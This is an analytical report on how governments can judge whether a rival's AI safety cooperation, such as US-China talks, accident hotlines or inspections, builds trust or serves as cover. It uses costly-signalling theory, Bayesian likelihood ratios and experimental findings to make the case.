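# How to tell whether a rival's AI safety cooperation builds trust or serves as cover

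## The question and the four signs

Governments that compete to build artificial intelligence also talk to one another about its dangers, such as models escaping their developers' control, terrorists using AI to design a pathogen, and automated weapons misfiring in a crisis. These talks produce anything from a statement of principles to a standing channel between officials. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to open such a dialogue, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

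An offer of AI safety talks is hard to interpret because a rival could make it for different reasons. It may want to limit the most dangerous work on both sides. Or it may want its competitor to relax, delay export controls or look unreasonable for refusing, while its own laboratories keep working at full speed. This report calls the government whose intentions are in doubt the sender, and the one trying to read them the receiver. The receiver may end up slowing down alone if it trusts a sender that is stalling. But if it dismisses a sincere one, it loses a chance of restraint that may not come back and gives the sender a reason to think talking is useless.

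The United States and China each send signals about AI safety cooperation and interpret the other's, and each suspects the other's motives. According to Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), China fears that talk of AI safety is a pretext for preserving America's technological edge, while American officials allege that China sends spies to unofficial dialogues.

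A rival's intentions seem to matter while a pact is being negotiated, because someone has to decide whether to spend years negotiating it and what to hold back in the meantime. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a workable pact would rest on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, with no need for trust, and that seems right once the pact is finished. A rival's willingness to accept an enforceable brake is also some of the best evidence of what it wants.

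### Three kinds of cooperation

In trust-building cooperation, a government engages to reveal its intentions and make larger mutual restraint possible. In cooperation as cover, it engages mainly to make others less wary, delay restrictions or gain standing, while it keeps building AI without restraint. A third possibility, which most arguments about a rival's motives leave out, is narrow cooperation, in which a government sincerely tries to prevent accidents but does not plan to let that lead to restraint.

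Suppose two governments agree to alert each other whenever a model breaks out of its testing environment. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, has called for a similar channel. Both governments could sincerely support the agreement and send every warning on time without slowing any training run. A state that intends to win the race still has good reason to want the alerts, since a rival's runaway model could hurt it as badly as one of its own. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, described roughly this position in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), saying that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe and both have professed the value of AI for global competition.

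An observer who overlooks narrow cooperation is likely to misjudge the rival twice. When the alert channel works, the observer concludes that the rival is building trust and expects limits on development to follow. After the limits fail to appear and the laboratories keep growing, the observer decides that the channel was a trick from the start. But the rival was honest about accidents throughout and never promised anything else.

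Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, a study of how states signal their goals, describes this difficulty in general terms. A receiver often cannot tell which issue motivated a cooperative act, so it does not know whether the act bears on something it cares about a great deal or very little. Senders whose goals conflict with the receiver's have a reason to maintain this uncertainty, because they gain if the receiver treats cooperation on a side issue as evidence of their attitude on the main one.

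Governments also join talks for reasons that fit all three kinds of cooperation. Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) that former American officials value AI safety talks partly for the insight they give into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Sincere and cynical governments would both want that information, so a government's eagerness to meet is almost no help in telling which kind of cooperation it is offering.

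### The four signs

If turning up is weak evidence, a receiver needs stronger evidence. A sign here means any observable act or omission that helps indicate whether the cooperation builds trust or serves as cover. Four such signs come up repeatedly.

A costly commitment is an act that a dishonest rival would lose too much by imitating. The loss may come immediately or only if the rival later breaks its word. A government would make a costly commitment by shutting down a large training cluster for a year where everyone could see it was idle, but not by announcing deep concern about such clusters.

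A rival that accepts inspection or data sharing lets the other side check its claims. A government might allow foreign engineers into a data centre to confirm that the chips there run only the work it has declared. The value of this access depends largely on whether the engineers can also learn about undeclared data centres.

Whether a government says the same thing at home and abroad is the easiest of the four signs to observe. Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) that the two governments were discussing AI guardrails in September 2026 while President Trump publicly rejected them. A mismatch like that has at least two possible explanations. The government may be misleading its rival in private, or it may be playing to voters in public and mean what it tells the rival.

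Continuity through crises means that the cooperation continues when relations worsen for some other reason, such as a spying scandal or new sanctions. Official American and Chinese talks on AI safety stopped for two years before the governments agreed to resume them, a gap Thorbecke noted in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026). Whether such a gap counts against a sender depends on who stopped the talks and why, because governments let useful talks lapse out of neglect as well as bad faith.

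### How much a sign is worth

A sign is useful only to the extent that a sincere rival is more likely to give it than an insincere one. Intelligence analysts know this point from Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of articles written for the CIA between 1978 and 1986. Its chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out a procedure that the US National Academies describe as perhaps the best known structured technique in the field. The analyst writes the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then takes one piece of evidence at a time and asks how well it fits each explanation, instead of gathering support for a favourite.

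Much of the evidence fits every hypothesis. Heuer compares it to a fever, which is strong evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness. The chapter's main example is an invented analysis of a real question from 1993, whether Iraq would retaliate after American forces bombed its intelligence headquarters. Saddam Hussein's public statement is included in the table but doesn't help separate the hypotheses, because he might promise to hold back and then strike, or threaten a strike and not carry it out. More frequent or longer radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents abroad do help, because Iraq would be more likely to make them if it were planning to retaliate.

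Heuer also suggests a refinement, which is to write a number in each cell: the probability of seeing this evidence if this explanation is true. Divide the number for a sincere sender by the number for an insincere one and the result is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the sign cannot tell the two apart. The further the ratio lies from 1, in either direction, the more a receiver should change its mind. The rule for changing it is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in terms of odds (the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false):

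$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{sincere})}{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{not sincere})}$$

This example leaves out narrow cooperation. A receiver is 40% confident that its rival wants trust-building cooperation and 60% confident that it wants cover, so the odds of sincerity are 0.4 to 0.6, or 0.67. The rival then signs a joint statement on AI safety. Nearly any government would sign one, so we assume the probability of signing is 0.95 for a sincere rival and 0.90 for an insincere one. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.06, which raises the odds to 0.70 and the receiver's confidence from 40% to about 41%. The table compares this with what happens when the receiver asks for site visits instead.

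| What the rival does | Probability if sincere | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | Confidence afterwards (from 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs a joint statement | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | about 41% |
| Accepts site visits | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | about 77% |
| Refuses site visits | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.56 | about 27% |

All the numbers are illustrative, because nobody has a record of several hundred safety dialogues that would let us count how often insincere governments give outsiders access. But the arithmetic does show some things that are easy to miss.

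A joint statement is only weak evidence. Ten such statements, each fully independent of the rest, would raise the receiver's confidence from 40% to 53%. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its adversaries about powerful AI, similarly describes diplomatic contact as noisy evidence that still has some value.

The result for site visits depends on the assumed 0.1 chance that an insincere rival accepts them. If that rival can choose which building to show, it may well accept a quarter of the time. The ratio then drops from 5 to 2, and the receiver ends up 57% confident that the rival is sincere instead of 77%. The receiver therefore has to consider how easily an insincere government could go along, as well as how often sincere ones accept. Heuer recommends noting beside each item of evidence how easily someone could conceal or fake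 it.

A receiver can multiply the ratios of several signs only if, given the rival's intentions, one sign doesn't make the others more likely. Suppose the rival accepts site visits and hands over safety data, and each sign has a ratio of 5. Multiplying the ratios raises the receiver's confidence from 40% to 94%. But if the leader wanted a successful summit and gave a single order for both, the data would have arrived whenever the visits did. The second sign then adds nothing, and the receiver's confidence should be 77%, the same as after one sign. Diplomats tend to bundle concessions, so treating them as separate evidence is probably a common mistake.

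Suppose the receiver now considers narrow cooperation too, and starts at 40% for trust-building, 30% for narrow cooperation and 30% for cover. The rival then sets up a working accident hotline, which has a probability of 0.9 under either of the first two and 0.3 under cover. Confidence in trust-building rises to 50%, but all of the gain comes from cover, which falls to 12.5%. Narrow cooperation also rises, to 37.5%, so the odds of trust-building against narrow cooperation are still four to three. The hotline is good evidence that the rival fears accidents, but it doesn't help the receiver judge whether the rival would ever accept restraint as well.

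Deception needs separate handling because a competent deceiver leaves little trace. Heuer tells analysts not to reject the possibility just because they see no sign of it, but to keep it open until they have disproved it or have searched systematically and found nothing. Being willing to drop the possibility after such a search is just as important. A receiver that treats every clean inspection as proof of how well the rival hides things has set its likelihood ratios to 1 or below in advance, so nothing the rival does could reassure it.

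### An early application to AI policy

An act is persuasive when a liar would have much to lose by doing it. This idea is much older than the current AI competition, but writers on AI policy took it up in earnest in 2023. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) applied it mainly to companies and asked how "fakeable" each signal is, meaning how easily someone could send it without doing the thing it stands for. In October 2023, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the idea to governments as well in *Decoding Intentions*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

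The report defines costly signals as statements or actions that will harm the sender politically, financially or in reputation if it fails to make good on a promise or threat. It sorts them into four types according to when the sender bears the cost and whether it can recover it. It suggests forms each type could take in AI, including public commitments to test models, licensing requirements for algorithms, long-term accounting for the chips in data centres, and investment in interpretable models. Three case studies cover military AI, the American government's promotion of "democratic AI" that respects human rights and privacy, and how companies release large language models. CSET wanted policymakers to build such signals into their strategies and to rehearse them with allies and competitors in tabletop exercises, where officials act out a crisis.

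The report deals with threats as well as reassurance, but its cautions apply directly here. Signals can be noisy or unintentional, and they can confuse the people who receive them. Private firms do much of the work in AI and may weigh the consequences differently from their home government, so a rival could mistake a company's product launch for state policy. Some signals also harm the sender more than it expected. By championing democratic AI, for example, Washington risks a breach with partners who do not share those values, as well as accusations of hypocrisy. In the terms used above, this kind of noise pulls likelihood ratios towards 1, because sincere senders sometimes fail to give the expected sign and insincere ones sometimes give it by accident.

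CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* lists another problem, which is that transparency can conflict with privacy and security. Brundage writes in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that the information needed to show an AI project is harmless may also compromise its security or trade secrets. Brundage does not think this is hopeless. Adversaries have inspected each other's nuclear weapons facilities, and inspectors routinely visit chemical factories under rules that protect intellectual property. Where AI has no comparable rules, many governments with nothing sinister to hide will turn inspectors away. The example therefore gives a sincere rival only an even chance of accepting site visits, so a refusal lowers the receiver's confidence only to 27%.

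## When a cooperative act reveals intentions

In the site-visit example, the receiver assumed that an insincere rival would let inspectors in one time out of ten. Signalling theory instead derives such probabilities from the sender's incentives. If the receiver can estimate what each kind of sender would gain by winning its trust and lose by cooperating, it can predict which of them will cooperate and work out the likelihood ratio from that.

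### From conventions to costs

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the American political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. Signals are statements or acts whose meaning rests on convention, such as a diplomatic note, a toast at a summit or a minister's promise to pause a training run. A dishonest government can send them as easily as an honest one. Indices carry some evidence in themselves, because observers believe the sender could not easily produce them if the impression they give were false. A drop in the electricity flowing into the data centre would be an index that the run had paused. But an index is only as reliable as its connection to the behaviour it is supposed to reveal, and a government that knows its rival is watching the power lines can move the run to another site.

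Later writers call both of these signals and ask what the sender gives up to send each one. The idea comes from Michael Spence's 1973 economic model of the job market. Employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but if studying is harder for less able people, a degree is evidence of ability even when the applicant learned nothing useful. Most of the difficulty in reassuring a rival is in finding acts that are harder for an insincere party than for a sincere one.

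The standard account for governments is Fearon's (1997) *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, which describes two ways for leaders to make their words believable. A leader ties hands by making a commitment that will hurt them later if they break it, typically by angering voters who heard it. A leader sinks costs by spending something immediately, for instance by mobilising troops. In Fearon's model leaders never bluff either way, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. Slantchev's (2005) *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* points out that mobilisation does both at once, because it uses up money and makes the army more likely to win. In a model that includes both effects, leaders can bluff.

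Fearon's two costs differ in when the sender incurs them and in whether they depend on what it does later. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) noticed that these properties allow four combinations, only two of which researchers had studied. The other two are installment costs, which the sender will incur later whatever it does, and reducible costs, which it incurs now but can recover by keeping its word.

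| Type of cost | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change it? | An example in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At once | No | Destroying a stock of advanced chips in front of foreign witnesses |
| Tied-hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | Promising voters and allies that no laboratory will exceed a set training limit |
| Installment | Later, often repeatedly | No | Signing a binding ten-year contract to fund a resident team of foreign inspectors |
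| Reducible | At once | Yes, the sender recovers the cost by keeping its word | Depositing money with a neutral country that returns it if the sender respects the limit |

Most real acts combine these kinds of cost. In Quek's example of an American nuclear base on an ally's soil, building the base is a sunk cost and running it is an installment cost. Destroying chips is a sunk cost that also slows whatever the sender does next. Unlike sunk costs, installment costs can end early if a later government stops paying them. A receiver should therefore discount the ten-year inspection contract for the chance that such a government sends the inspectors home in year three.

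Reducible costs help explain why governments take notice of gestures that are cheap and barely improve the sender's military position, a puzzle Jervis raised. President Kennedy made such gestures during the Berlin crisis of 1961, and Quek observes that they included civil defence and plans for fallout shelters. Shelters do little to win a war, but they make fighting one less painful, so a government that has built them is more likely to carry out its threat. The same reasoning applies to promises. A government might install monitoring equipment in its data centres before any treaty requires it, which would waste money unless a treaty followed. In Quek's experiments, which concerned threats, only reducible costs added credibility even when they were small.

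### Separating and pooling

Suppose a receiver will ease its export controls for any sender that carries out a certain safety measure. Winning this trust is worth 6 to a sincere sender and 10 to a sender seeking cover, which gets the same relief and also gains an advantage while the receiver relaxes. A sender that does nothing gets 0. The table shows each sender's net payoff from different measures.

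| Measure | Sincere sender | Sender seeking cover | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost of 5 | 6 − 5 = 1 | 10 − 5 = 5 | Both |
| Sunk cost of 7 | 6 − 7 = −1 | 10 − 7 = 3 | Only the sender seeking cover |
| Measure costing the sincere sender 1 and the other 12 | 6 − 1 = 5 | 10 − 12 = −2 | Only the sincere sender |
| The same measure when deception is worth 50 | 6 − 1 = 5 | 50 − 12 = 38 | Both |

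When cooperation requires a sacrifice of 5, both the sincere sender and the one seeking cover make it. Game theorists call this a pooling outcome. Because both types behave alike, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the receiver learns nothing. Raising the sacrifice to 7 does not solve the problem, because the sincere sender gives up while the one seeking cover still makes it. A receiver that understood this would distrust any sender that made the larger sacrifice. Neither sender could then gain trust by making it, so in the end neither would.

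The third measure produces a separating outcome, in which the types act differently and the receiver can tell them apart. Inspections that search for undeclared data centres might work this way. A sincere government loses some staff time and a few commercial secrets, whereas one with a hidden project has to close it or get caught. Writing $B$ for the benefit of being trusted and $c$ for the cost of the measure, separation needs

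$$c_{\text{sincere}} < B_{\text{sincere}} \quad \text{and} \quad c_{\text{cover}} > B_{\text{cover}}$$

A sunk cost is the same for sincere and insincere senders. To separate them here, it would have to be above 10 to deter the insincere sender and below 6 for the sincere one to accept it, which is impossible. Sunk costs can separate the two types only when sincere senders value trust more than insincere ones do, and there is little reason to expect that in a race for a powerful technology.

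The last row shows the effect of a power shift. For example, the sender may expect its next generation of models to free it permanently from outside pressure, which raises the value of a successful deception to 50. The same inspections then no longer deter a sender seeking cover. It would accept them and the loss of its hidden project, and wait.

A receiver rarely knows which of the last two rows applies. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that a sender seeking cover is after the larger prize, it should expect the measure with probability 1 from a sincere sender and 0.3 from one seeking cover. The measure is then useful evidence of sincerity but far from proof, since the likelihood ratio of 3.3 would raise the 40% confidence in the earlier example to 69%.

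### Why reassurance is harder than threatening

Fearon's theory was built around threats, where a state wants others to believe that it will fight, but reassurance requires them to believe that it won't. Andrew Kydd, who developed much of the theory of reassurance, distinguishes states that prefer mutual cooperation from states that would rather cheat a partner who cooperates. Two states that prefer cooperation may still arm against each other because neither can see what the other prefers. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Kydd describes how they can build trust in stages, cooperating first on something of limited importance, such as trade, and moving on to security if that goes well. In AI, the first stage might be an incident hotline and the second a limit on training.

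Yoder is less hopeful and argues that a state has reason to reassure another only under certain conditions. The receiver must be unsure of the sender's goals, and the sender must not be so hostile that it would rather take what it wants immediately. The receiver must also be able to protect itself in ways that hurt the sender. Export controls on AI chips meet this last condition, but they create a problem for the country imposing them, because they give a rival government a reason to offer reassurance whether or not it is sincere.

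Yoder then identifies three barriers that make reassurance harder than signalling resolve, the first of which is shifting power. A weaker state cooperates partly because stronger states would punish it otherwise, so its cooperation is a poor guide to how it will behave once it no longer fears punishment. If it has hostile plans, it has even more reason to cooperate, since revealing them early could provoke opposition that stops its rise. China's cooperation with American-led institutions in the early 2000s could have meant that it was content or that it was waiting until it was stronger, and Washington hedged. Shifting power makes a rising state's threats more credible, because a state that is already willing to fight will be more willing as it grows stronger.

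Yoder's main example is a weaker state catching up. In AI, the leading state could equally be the one whose power is about to jump. Chinese officials judging American promises would then face the same problem that American officials faced with China twenty years earlier.

The second barrier is that reassuring acts tend to be expensive even for honest senders. A leader who issues a public threat and means it will never pay the price of backing down, and the weapons bought to support the threat are useful if war comes. Promises of restraint offer few bargains like these. Yoder goes through the main candidates:

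- Cutting forces or passing up an easy chance to expand leaves the sender weaker against every other country.
- Arms control persuades only if the terms favour the receiver, because a hostile state would happily sign a deal that improved its own position.
- Buying only defensive weapons is costly where offensive ones are more efficient. Where defensive ones are more efficient, many hostile states would choose them anyway.
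- Supporting the receiver's international institutions costs money that a friendly state can save by letting the receiver pay. Late in the nineteenth century, Britain struggled to tell whether a protectionist United States opposed free trade or was just enjoying it at Britain's expense.

Public promises don't solve this. Hawkish voters are unlikely to punish a leader for breaking a promise to a rival, and allies will do so only if they object to the change, matter to the sender and could credibly walk away. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) argues more generally that governments usually avoid tying their hands because they want to stay flexible. So the small model's cost of 1 for a sincere sender is often too low. A government that caps its training runs to reassure one competitor also falls behind the others. If the real cost is 7, a sincere government refuses and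 offers something weaker, which an insincere one can copy.

The third barrier, which also affects narrow cooperation, is doubt about which issue motivates an act. Yoder compares it to solving one equation with two unknowns, since the receiver knows neither what the sender wants on each issue nor how much it cares about each. China's claims in the South China Sea could reflect interest in natural resources, national identity, regional military power or control of shipping. The United States has little stake in the first two and a large stake in the others. Nazi Germany exploited this kind of doubt in the 1930s by telling Britain and France that it only wanted to unite ethnic Germans.

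Observers can also mistake a quarrel over particular issues for broader hostility. In the nineteenth century, the United States quarrelled with Britain over disputes in the Western Hemisphere that mattered much more to Americans. Once those disputes were settled in America's favour, the two countries turned out to agree on most of what Britain cared about. This problem affects threats less, because a state that wants concessions has good reason to reveal where it wants them. In the 1960s the United States acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin easier to believe.

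An AI accident hotline doesn't show whether a rival would accept limits, because a government gives up little by joining one either way. To judge a rival's attitude to restraint, a government needs to see it do something that would be a major sacrifice for any government determined to win the race, however much that government feared accidents.

### Hedging and retrenchment

Yoder thinks reassurance is difficult but still possible under these conditions, and describes two ways a receiver can make a rising sender's behaviour more informative.

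The receiver can hedge by keeping up limited opposition however well the sender behaves. Deception is then less rewarding, because even perfect behaviour no longer wins full trust. Suppose that in the small model the receiver keeps some export controls permanently and continues its own research, cutting the value of trust from 50 to 11 for the sender seeking cover and from 6 to 3 for the sincere one. Inspections now leave the sender seeking cover with −1 and the sincere one with 2, so once again only the sincere sender gains by accepting them. But a hedge that pushed the sincere sender's benefit below 1 would drive it away as well. Still, this suggests that offering to lift every control in return for good behaviour is a mistake, because it makes the reward for deception as large as possible.

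The receiver can also retrench, or withdraw from a region, which removes the pressure that made the sender behave. A hostile sender then has less reason to hide its aims. An equivalent in AI might be to lift one chip export control that the receiver can do without and watch what the sender does with the chips. If the sender is hostile, however, the test makes it stronger. In other models that Yoder cites, alliances, transparency and institutions can also help with reassurance, but each only under limited conditions.

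### When the prize is decisive advantage

Patell and Guest consider an extreme case of the power shift, in which the United States is about to acquire AI so powerful that it could impose its will on any other country indefinitely. This position is known as a decisive strategic advantage. They think it may not be possible, but a rival that believed it was might attack first. They therefore ask how Washington could show that it would not use such an advantage to threaten other countries' survival.

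In their model, the sender is either restrained or aggressive. It sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to start a preventive war. If there is no war, the sender gains its advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Suppose, for illustration, that war would set the sender back 20, and that exploiting the advantage is worth 50 to an aggressive sender and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained sender would accept a sunk cost of up to 20 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would accept up to 70, because it also gains the 50 from exploiting its advantage. Any sunk cost high enough to deter the aggressive sender would therefore deter the restrained one too, which is a starker version of the small model's result. Installment costs fail for the same reason, because the sender bears them whether or not it exploits its advantage.

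Penalties that depend on later conduct, by contrast, protect the rival by changing what the sender will do, but reveal almost nothing about what it wants. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, draws the same distinction, between commitment and signalling, in describing Fearon's tied hands and sunk costs. If the sender will lose at least 50 by exploiting its advantage, an aggressive sender holds back just as a restrained one does. Both will agree to the penalty, so the rival is safe from either but still can't tell them apart. Patell and Guest find an exception only where an aggressive sender would rather fight at once than accept the penalty and leave its advantage unused.

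The penalty must still matter when the sender could break its promise. An American president may lose few votes for breaking a promise if doing so seems to benefit America, and foreign governments would have little power to punish a country that had become stronger than they were. Patell and Guest therefore consider reducible costs more promising than reputation, because the sender has handed over something of value in advance. Their main example is escrow, in which a third party holds assets and returns them only if the sender keeps its commitment. If the assets are returned on a fixed date, an aggressive sender can wait until then to act. One solution is to house a large share of America's AI chips permanently in a country the United States does not control. American companies could use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a violation.

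The idea is ingenious, but the power shift could undermine it too. Sums that look enormous today might be trivial to a country with powerful AI, and an aggressive sender might take its property back by force. Patell and Guest admit that no government is close to accepting anything like it.

They also describe what they call the type-shift problem. Signalling models usually assume that a sender's intentions stay fixed, but governments change and so do the people in them, perhaps more than usual when absolute power comes within reach. Suppose the rival is sure that the sender is restrained today and puts the chance of a change at $p$. If a preventive war would cost the rival $c$ and domination would cost it $V$, it refrains from attacking only when

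$$p \leq \frac{c}{V}$$

If war would do a country 20 units of harm and domination would do it 100, a 21% chance that its rival's next leadership will be aggressive would be enough for it to start a war, however sincere the current leadership is. No signal the rival sends today can remove that risk entirely. Patell and Guest suggest that continuing diplomacy helps somewhat, since each new contact gives the country fresh evidence about whether its rival's intentions have changed.

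The outlook improves if the rival is also uncertain about the technology. It might see a 70% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70% chance that the United States would get there first if so, and a 70% chance that the United States would then abuse its position. Multiplied together, these give a 34% risk, above the 20% at which the rival would attack. If Washington persuaded the rival to lower only the last estimate, to 40%, the risk would fall just below 20%. That would not require proof of restraint, and modest evidence might be enough.

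### Whether intentions can be known at all

Some scholars think states cannot get even modest evidence of a rival's intentions. Sebastian Rosato of the University of Notre Dame argues in International Security's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015) that great powers cannot reach confident conclusions about each other's intentions. Only a handful of people in any government know its plans for using force, and they can lie about them. Behaviour also reveals little, because states rarely disarm enough to prove their aims are peaceful. Delegates to the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 could not even agree on which weapons were defensive. The major security institutions have not been able to penalise members for breaking their rules, so joining one is poor evidence of peaceful aims. Future intentions are even harder to judge, because leaders change their minds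 or are replaced.

Rosato argues that even knowing a state's goals would not reveal its intentions, because a country that only wants security may decide to get it by eliminating its rivals. Similarly, according to one of the letters collected by Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026), China's tolerance of risk has risen with its capabilities, even if its goals have stayed the same.

Charles Glaser and Kydd were among the scholars who replied to Rosato in *Correspondence* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues 2015). Both had argued for years that states can learn about each other from military policy. Glaser argues that a state interested only in its own security often has good reason to cooperate, and that arms control, unilateral restraint and a preference for defensive forces can each reveal its motives. Kydd goes further, arguing that signals that distinguish trustworthy states from untrustworthy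 ones will always be available, so if reassurance fails, the natural conclusion is that at least one side was not trustworthy. Yoder notes that both concede honest states may have to make sacrifices to send these signals.

Kydd's stronger claim looks hard to sustain given the preceding models. When a sunk cost of 7 drives away the sincere sender, reassurance fails even though nobody has shown bad faith. A receiver that followed Kydd's rule would blame rivals for refusing measures it would refuse itself. Rosato, by contrast, sets a very high standard by asking for confidence. A government choosing whether to spend another year on talks can act on much weaker evidence, such as the likelihood ratio of 3.3 in the inspection example.

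*Against Optimism*, a chapter of Rosato's 2021 book, also rejects the claim that several weak clues can combine into a dependable one. The claim holds if the clues are independent, since five clues with a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 each would raise a receiver's confidence from 40% to 84%. But a sender that is waiting for a power shift will supply all five for the same reason, so together they are worth little more than one. Rosato's objection is therefore strongest when a large shift is coming, and much weaker when the sender has little to gain by waiting.

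The two sides disagree even about the end of the Cold War, which should be the strongest case for reassurance. Kydd treats Gorbachev's concessions as costly signals that persuaded the West. Rosato argues in *Intentions in Great Power Politics* that Washington and Moscow remained acutely uncertain about each other from 1985 to 1990 and kept competing. Both could be partly right, since American officials may have become much less suspicious of Moscow without ever being sure of its intentions.

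## Experiments on how people read costly signals

In the models described so far, a receiver works out which senders would accept a given cost and changes its mind accordingly. Political scientists have tested this assumption by putting people in invented crises or simple games and varying the cost of a signal. Most experiments concern military threats, where the cost is supposed to make the sender look willing to fight. Few test whether a cost makes a sender look peaceful, and none of the experiments described here involves AI.

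### Threats

Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible*, ran three experiments on sunk costs. Some participants sent threats and others decided whether to give in. Quek randomly gave some senders a stronger reason to carry out the threat (high resolve) and set the cost of the signal so that, in theory, only they would pay it. Roughly as the theory predicts, senders with high resolve were more likely to pay. But receivers were about as likely to give in whether or not the sender had paid. About half of receivers gave in even when the threat was free (51% in an online version and 56% in one with a sample from MIT).

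The senders had expected their spending to have more effect. If governments make the same mistake, one could give up something valuable to reassure a rival, get nothing in return, and conclude that the rival never wanted to cooperate.

The cost in those games was low, so receivers might have thought it too small to matter. Quek later tested larger costs on 1,707 American adults, recruited in December 2017 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They read that Country X was threatening war unless Country Z left a disputed territory. Each person saw one of the four types of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. They rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The table gives the average ratings.

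| Type of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied-hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For every type except reducible costs, a small cost was no more convincing than none. Average credibility was slightly lower with a small cost, but the difference could be chance. Quek thinks this supports Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal suggests the sender isn't resolved enough to send a bigger one. High costs raised credibility, although for installment costs the gain over a free threat was small enough to be chance. People may discount costs that a sender will only incur later.

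A cost of zero should mean the same thing for every type, yet the ratings in the first column range from 3.11 to 4.45. That gap is wider than the difference a high cost made for any type except reducible costs. People were probably responding to the wording of the scenarios as well as to the cost, so it is safer to compare numbers along a row than down a column.

Quek left the countries unnamed so that opinions of real countries would not affect the answers. This isolates the effect of the cost, but a government judging a rival's AI policy has decades of history with that rival.

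People who read such signals for a government might do it better than the public. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment with decision-makers from the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Tied hands and sunk costs both raised the politicians' and the public's estimates of a sender's resolve. The politicians differed in how credible they found the signals, and their general outlook on foreign policy explained more of this difference than their military or political experience did.

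These results look more encouraging than those from Quek's games, but surveys measure what people believe, while games measure how they act on those beliefs. Someone might raise their estimate of a threat's credibility from 40% to 50% and still not give in, because their threshold is 60%. A government may likewise say that a rival looks more sincere without changing its export controls.

### Promises and concessions

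A receiver's existing opinions seem to matter a great deal when the sender is trying to reassure. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2020) reports two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Costly signals were most likely to change the minds of people who had needed reassurance least, so the signals pushed opinions further apart. The paper attributes this to motivated scepticism, a tendency to accept information that fits one's outlook and look for faults in information that doesn't.

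This result suggests that reassurance is difficult, since the people a sender most needs to persuade are the suspicious ones. But it may not apply to AI safety cooperation, because the Iran deal was a bitter partisan issue in the United States and the participants were not officials reading inspection reports. People might have less fixed opinions about an unfamiliar AI safety measure, at least until politicians start arguing about it.

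Officials usually decide in groups, but one of Kertzer's experiments suggests that this does not correct one member's prejudice. Groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed them less when they received new information. This experiment also concerned resolve, so it is only indirect evidence about how a committee would judge a peaceful gesture.

People can also place too much trust in a promise that took effort to send. *Real-effort and Communication* (Bradley, 2024) varied how much effort participants had to put into sending a promise. Recipients trusted the more laborious promises more often, but the people who sent them were no more trustworthy. When Bradley asked recipients directly, they didn't say that the more laborious promises were more reliable, so something other than a judgement about honesty was affecting their choices.

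The same effect could occur with a joint statement on AI that took diplomats eight months to negotiate. A receiver may feel that a rival deserves some trust for that effort, even though an insincere rival would also have spent eight months negotiating.

Charging for signals can leave cooperative players worse off. *Cheap Talk is not Cheap*, by Aghadadashli, Kirchsteiger and Legros, reports an experiment in which players could signal a willingness to cooperate, either free or for a price. When the same signals had been sent, cooperative players chose the cooperative move more often if signalling had a price. But players signalled more often when it was free, and this effect was larger, so cooperative players reached the good outcome more often and earned more with free signals.

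The result depends on some players keeping their promises even when nothing forces them to, which is easier to expect of experimental subjects than of governments racing for a powerful technology. It does suggest that a receiver should not dismiss every gesture that requires little sacrifice, because some could help the two sides coordinate on accident prevention.

### Broken promises of restraint

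A tied-hands promise is credible only if somebody will punish the sender for breaking it. Yoder notes that experiments have found that people punish broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all.

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether voters punish leaders who break commitments to peace. *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (Takei, 2025) recounts a 2015 finding by Jack Levy and colleagues that Americans disapproved more of a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then joined it. Quek's *Type II Audience Costs* (2017) reported a similar result for a broken commitment to peace. But when Takei and Phil Paolino repeated the Levy experiment in 2023, they could not reproduce the result. Takei suggests that the effect may depend on the time and context.

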